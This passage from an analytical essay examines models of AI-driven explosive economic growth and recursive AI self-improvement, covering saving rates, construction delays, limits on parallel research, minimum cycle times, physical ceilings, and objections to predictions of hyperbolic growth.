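Long-run growth also rises steeply before the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double it. In the model, people would not see a sharp break at 13%. The six-year figure leaves out the bottlenecks that arise when AI cannot easily replace people in the remaining tasks.

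### Fast growth without new ideas

Growth can be very fast without being hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous maximum by 30% within a year. Using the previous maximum excludes rapid recoveries from disasters. Their model without technological progress reaches this rate if an AI worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves 20% of its output.

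In that model, labour has an exponent of 0.7 and conventional capital has the other 0.3. If we ignore depreciation and let the economy divide its investment in the best way, the growth rate is proportional to

s / c^0.7

where s is the saving rate and c the cost of an AI worker. Halving c raises growth by 62%, from 30% to 49% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If that continued, growth would keep rising even with the feedback from output to ideas switched off. It would be a Type I explosion, and it would last only as long as somebody kept making computing cheaper.

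The $15,000 cost covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu say that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000, and a 20% saving rate would produce growth of about 7% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require a saving rate of 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, but physical work could keep growth well below the headline figure for years.

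If AI workers and machines depreciated by 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40% of output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

The formula also applies only once AI workers do most of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Doubling a workforce that small adds little to world output. The stock of hardware has grown quickly since then, but the calculation also assumes that chip prices stay constant, and buyers who all want chips at once will drive prices up.

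Erdil and Besiroglu describe another way to get a burst of growth, which works even if people remain essential. As in the earlier example for research, AI that does 90% of all tasks eventually raises output 100-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output grows by 58% a year if the change takes 10 years, but by less than 10% a year if it takes 50. In either case, growth then returns to its old rate. The 100-fold rise requires a practically unlimited supply of AI workers. If they could do only nine times as much work on each task as people did before, output could rise at most tenfold.

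These bursts also affect hyperbolic growth, because they raise the starting rate. In the table, an economy with α = 1 that begins at 30% growth has 17 years to go instead of 170. But the burst must last long enough for knowledge growth to catch up with capital growth.

### Time to build

Investment takes time to become productive because chips need factories, and data centres need buildings and power. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

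A delay between paying for equipment and using it hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, but it becomes important when growth is fast. Suppose the delay is three years for all equipment. If output grows 2% a year, it was only 6% smaller when today's new equipment was paid for. If output doubles every year, it was one eighth of its current size.

Erdil and Besiroglu allow for delay by making the investment that takes effect today an average of past spending, with the most recent spending counting most. They report only a minor reduction in growth. How large it is depends on the average delay. If T is that delay and g₀ the growth rate without it, growth at a constant rate g must satisfy

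g · (1 + g·T) = g₀

because spending is 1+g·T times as large as the investment that takes effect. An average delay of one year lowers growth from 30% to 24%, and three years lowers it to 19%. The same three years would lower 3% growth only to 2.8%. Growth of 19% would still be far outside historical experience, but it would miss their definition of explosive growth.

Companies can make up for some of the delay by ordering early. AI compute has doubled every seven months, even though many of the facilities behind it take years to plan and build. Ordering early is harder when growth accelerates, because companies must finance factories for demand much larger than any they have seen. If they plan for the growth of recent years, they will build too little.

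Regulation could add to the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could restrict large training runs for some time, since the hardware is easy to detect, or require humans to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. They consider it unlikely that this would prevent explosive growth, because the potential gains are so large and AI becomes cheaper to train every year. They compare this to England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s onward, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. Even if restrictions on AI eventually failed too, they could delay explosive growth by several decades.

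### How many researchers can work at once

AI labour could expand faster than laboratories can find useful work for it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a research task that takes a person one working day. They get about 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction, while frontier AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

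Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models are wrong about what happens after automation because they omit a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. In Trammell's model, once a laboratory reaches this limit, additional researchers contribute nothing until better tools raise it. In the standard models, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by the same percentage, whether there are ten researchers or ten billion.

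He gives two reasons for such a limit. First, some experiments have to be done in sequence, and more chips do not shorten the sequence. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can come up with a million different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

The limit may rise a great deal when AI researchers take over from people, because they can share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers can eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

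Whether growth becomes hyperbolic depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual inequality still holds. If it rises more slowly, growth can still explode, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate forever.

The software loop gives a simple example. Suppose that the limit rises by p% whenever software efficiency rises by 1%. Once the limit binds, research effort grows in proportion to S^p instead of S, and the condition r > 1 becomes

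p·r > 1

With r = 1.4, p must be above 0.71. If p is 0.8, the loop passes the threshold but accelerates much less than Chan and colleagues' calculation implies.

Nobody has measured p. Trammell thinks past data are of little help because research was usually limited by a shortage of researchers before it reached the limit on parallel work. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work and whether better coordination tools help.

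### The shortest possible cycle

An AI system cannot help build its successor until the system itself exists, even if the workforce is perfectly coordinated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, treats the time for one cycle of the feedback loop as a separate quantity, called the generation time.

Growth becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the lengths of all future cycles add up to a finite total and the improvements made in them add up to infinity. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total, so growth stays finite at every date however large the improvement per cycle. When the total is finite, adding even the same small amount in every cycle is enough.

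The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still happen on Solomonoff's schedule, and computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in his model, they are 32 times as fast. From then on, speed increases 16-fold every year. This limit removes the singularity, but the consequences would be little easier to deal with.

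Ord thinks AI progress could follow a similar course. Automation would shorten the cycles until they approached some minimum, and the growth rate would rise from its present level to a much higher one. Growth would then be exponential at that rate until it ran into other limits.

The minimum time differs between parts of AI development. It takes seconds to revise the software that surrounds a model, months to design a better training method, and decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. But an AI system that only revised its surrounding software would probably soon run out of improvements. Chan and colleagues regard training runs as the most important slow step. Developers can partly avoid it by improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given capability with less training. How much these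 approaches can help is unknown.

The six-year simulation sets no minimum time for a cycle of improvement. With λ = 1 in all fields, software efficiency on its accelerating path doubles about every 11 days when one year is left. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the simulation would stop being accurate for software long before that point.

In an economy above the threshold, a fixed minimum delay before investment takes effect would keep output from becoming infinite in finite time. An average delay, like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, would only postpone the date when output becomes infinite, because some of each investment takes effect immediately.

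### What physical limits change

Few if any researchers who use these models expect output or intelligence to become infinite. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Ord lists several limits at which progress in AI could stop, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the energy of a single star. Long before reaching any of these limits, an AI system might be unable to learn certain skills because nobody has the data to teach them.

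When the feedback is strong, a distant ceiling hardly changes the timing. The earlier economy with ε = 1 and 2% initial growth becomes infinite in year 50. It is 10 times its original size in year 45, 100 times in the middle of year 50, and 1,000 times a few weeks before that year ends. Misestimating the ceiling by a factor of ten therefore moves the end of the acceleration by at most a few years.

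The ceiling on output matters far more when feedback is weak. In the economy with α = 0.8, output has to rise 3,500-fold before the growth rate doubles. US output per person has risen about sixteenfold since 1870. If land, energy or materials prevented a 3,500-fold rise, the growth rate would never double, even though the economy satisfied the combined-returns inequality throughout.

The meaning of an infinite value also depends on the measure. Infinite output would mean an infinite quantity of goods, but some other measures could really become infinite. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If that time were infinite, the system would no longer make mistakes on tasks of that kind, but it could still be unable to do many things that people can.

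### Does hyperbolic growth need exceptional evidence?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary prediction and needs exceptional evidence. Many things grow faster and faster for a while, but far fewer keep accelerating until they are thousands or millions of times as large.

The inequality partly answers this objection, because it predicts hyperbolic growth using a theory that economists developed to explain steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the theory fits both the Malthusian acceleration and its end. It also predicts that long-run growth won't be much faster than the highest rates of population growth, around 3% a year. Someone who accepts the theory on these grounds needs a more specific reason to reject its prediction for AI than the strangeness of the result, for example that AI can't do some essential task.

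But the inequality assumes that λ, φ, α and f stay constant, which is what Thorstad disputes with the word "sustained". Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year. For the growth rate to rise tenfold in the economy with α = 0.8, the exponents would have to stay the same while output rose about 600-billion-fold, which is far beyond the range that historical evidence covers.

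The software prediction requires much less. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast once software efficiency has risen about 360-fold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by two thirds a year since 2012, a rate that gives a 360-fold gain in five or six years. Efficiency has therefore already improved that much, though compute and the number of human researchers were growing at the same time. It is uncertain whether the returns would be the same with a fixed stock of chips and millions of AI researchers.

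Evidence of this kind can never be enough to support a prediction of infinite growth. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without the measure becoming infinite at any date. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against a literal singularity. It is much weaker against the prediction that output could grow by 30% a year for a decade, which requires AI workers to be cheap and able to do nearly all jobs, but does not require growth to accelerate.
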